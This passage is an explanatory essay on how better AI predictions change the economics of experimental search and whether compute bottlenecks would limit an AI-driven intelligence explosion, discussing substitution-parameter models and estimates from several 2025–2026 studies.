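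Suppose exactly one of 1,000 molecules works, finding it is worth $40 million, and each test costs $100,000. Without predictions, the search would take about 500 tests on average and cost $50 million, so nobody would start it. Suppose an AI then produces a shortlist of 100 molecules that has an 80% chance of including the right one. Working through the shortlist takes about 60 tests on average, so the inventor spends about $6 million on average for an 80% chance of $40 million. If the whole shortlist fails, searching the other 900 would cost about $45 million on average, so the inventor gives up.

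Better predictions have increased the number of tests here from none to about 60, because they have made a hopeless project worthwhile. A much more capable learner might therefore spend more on experiments in total than we do, but less per discovery.

The saving also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the inventor has to keep testing until the molecule is found, the shortlist reduces the average from about 500 tests to about 150. The average stays that high because one search in five has to continue into the remaining 900 molecules. A shortlist that is right 99% of the time brings it down to about 56. Even a shortlist of 100 that always included the molecule would take about 50 tests on average, so the AI would then have to shorten the list to reduce the number further.

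At the present approval rate of about 12%, companies test about eight drugs in people for each success. If better predictions raised the rate to 50%, they would test two, but each successful drug would still have to go through every stage of testing.

Agrawal and his co-authors also found that better predictions may achieve little unless somebody invests in testing. A laboratory that can run 60 tests a year can work through about one such shortlist a year, however many the AI produces.

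### Experiments on AI itself

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow. If AIs could do this research, they might build better AIs, which would do the research faster still. This feedback loop could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of progress take months or less. But the experiments use a great deal of computing power, or *compute*, which could slow the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments.

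Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, examined whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, $K$ is the compute available for research, and $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software. All three start at 1. The *substitution parameter* $\rho$ describes how well labour and compute can replace each other. If $\rho$ is 1, a researcher can make up for having no compute by thinking harder. If $\rho$ is extremely negative, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

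Any negative value of $\rho$ limits the pace of progress. As $L$ grows, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, so with $K$ fixed at 1 the pace approaches $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$. For $\rho = -0.2$ that limit is $2^5$, or 32, so unlimited numbers of AI researchers, however brilliant, would make AI software improve only 32 times as fast as it does now.

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if $\rho = 0$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.4$ |
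|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

A thirtyfold increase is large, but the ceiling falls quickly if $\rho$ is lower. Researchers at Epoch AI had suggested −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing, and that value limits the increase to about sixfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about twofold to about a hundredfold.

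He thinks the value for AI research is closer to zero, probably between −0.2 and 0. Factories can't do much with many extra workers at first, but over the years they reorganise to use them better, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within weeks. The economic studies also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become more intelligent. And when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same compute can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability.

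A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't make more of those possible. Davidson points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute. Progress in algorithms didn't slow down as a result. This is a good reply, although companies also hired many more researchers during those years, which may have hidden a slowdown.

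One commenter on the post objected to the formula itself, using the example of a rather slow person, Bob, who works on AI alone with all of today's compute. If Bob's labour is set to 1, the formula with $\rho = -0.4$ implies that no number of geniuses could speed up his research more than about sixfold. But today's companies are far more than six times as fast as Bob would be. The ceiling therefore depends on whether labour or compute is scarcer at the start, and Davidson assumed that they matter equally.

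The ceiling depends heavily on that assumption. At $\rho = -0.2$, it falls from 32 to about 8 if compute has a weight of two thirds instead of a half, and rises to 243 if the weight is one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest the lower ceiling. The thirtyfold figure is best read as an illustration of how the formula works.

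### Attempts to measure the limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the parameter from the behaviour of AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

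They report the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. Values above 1 mean there is no ceiling. Their first estimate was 2.58, or a $\rho$ of about 0.6, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could pay for at the scale of the largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them. The new estimate was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

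So the same data imply either no ceiling or no speed-up, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that if the proportion changed a lot over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their results don't justify choosing −0.2 over another value.

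Researchers still hadn't settled the question in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In the meantime, they estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop without needing a value for $\rho$. They measured AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

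1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. A 1% increase in effort therefore goes with about a 1% increase in efficiency.
2. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score of the resulting AI.
3. The loop therefore speeds itself up, without more people or compute, if each extra point increases research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

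To see how close the real figure is, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much such tools help them. But the benefit per point seems to be growing, so the average over the whole period may understate the current benefit.

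A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the growth, because each further improvement in the AIs would increase research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that recent improvements in algorithms have mostly helped large models. If that continues, AI researchers might invent excellent algorithms that do little good until somebody builds more computers. Cunningham and colleagues show how the gains from a partial improvement can run out. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total compute, just as instant thinking only doubles the speed of the two-year project.

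An intelligence explosion isn't certain even if limits on experiments are ignored. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled only the replacement of human thinking by AI and left out limits on compute for experiments. The explosion happened in 49% of simulations. It required AIs to take over more kinds of research task and to do each task with less compute. Slow progress in reducing compute per task prevented it more often than slow progress in taking over new kinds of task.

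In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do also limit research output. Unlimited AI labour raises output about sixfold if AIs can do half of the tasks, and over 360-fold if they can do 90%. If running experiments always requires some human work, the limit on output depends heavily on how large that human share is.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are more worried that the loop will accelerate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation, if the historical returns to research continued and nothing else got in the way.

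Training a leading model can take three months or more. To progress faster, developers would have to improve existing models repeatedly or find much quicker ways to train new ones, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. They also consider the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but this obstacle disappears if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

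Even Chan and colleagues accept that AIs that are better than people at everything might not speed up other technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of special materials and satisfy regulators. They contrast a virus with its vaccine. An AI could help design both faster, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and give it to one patient at a time.
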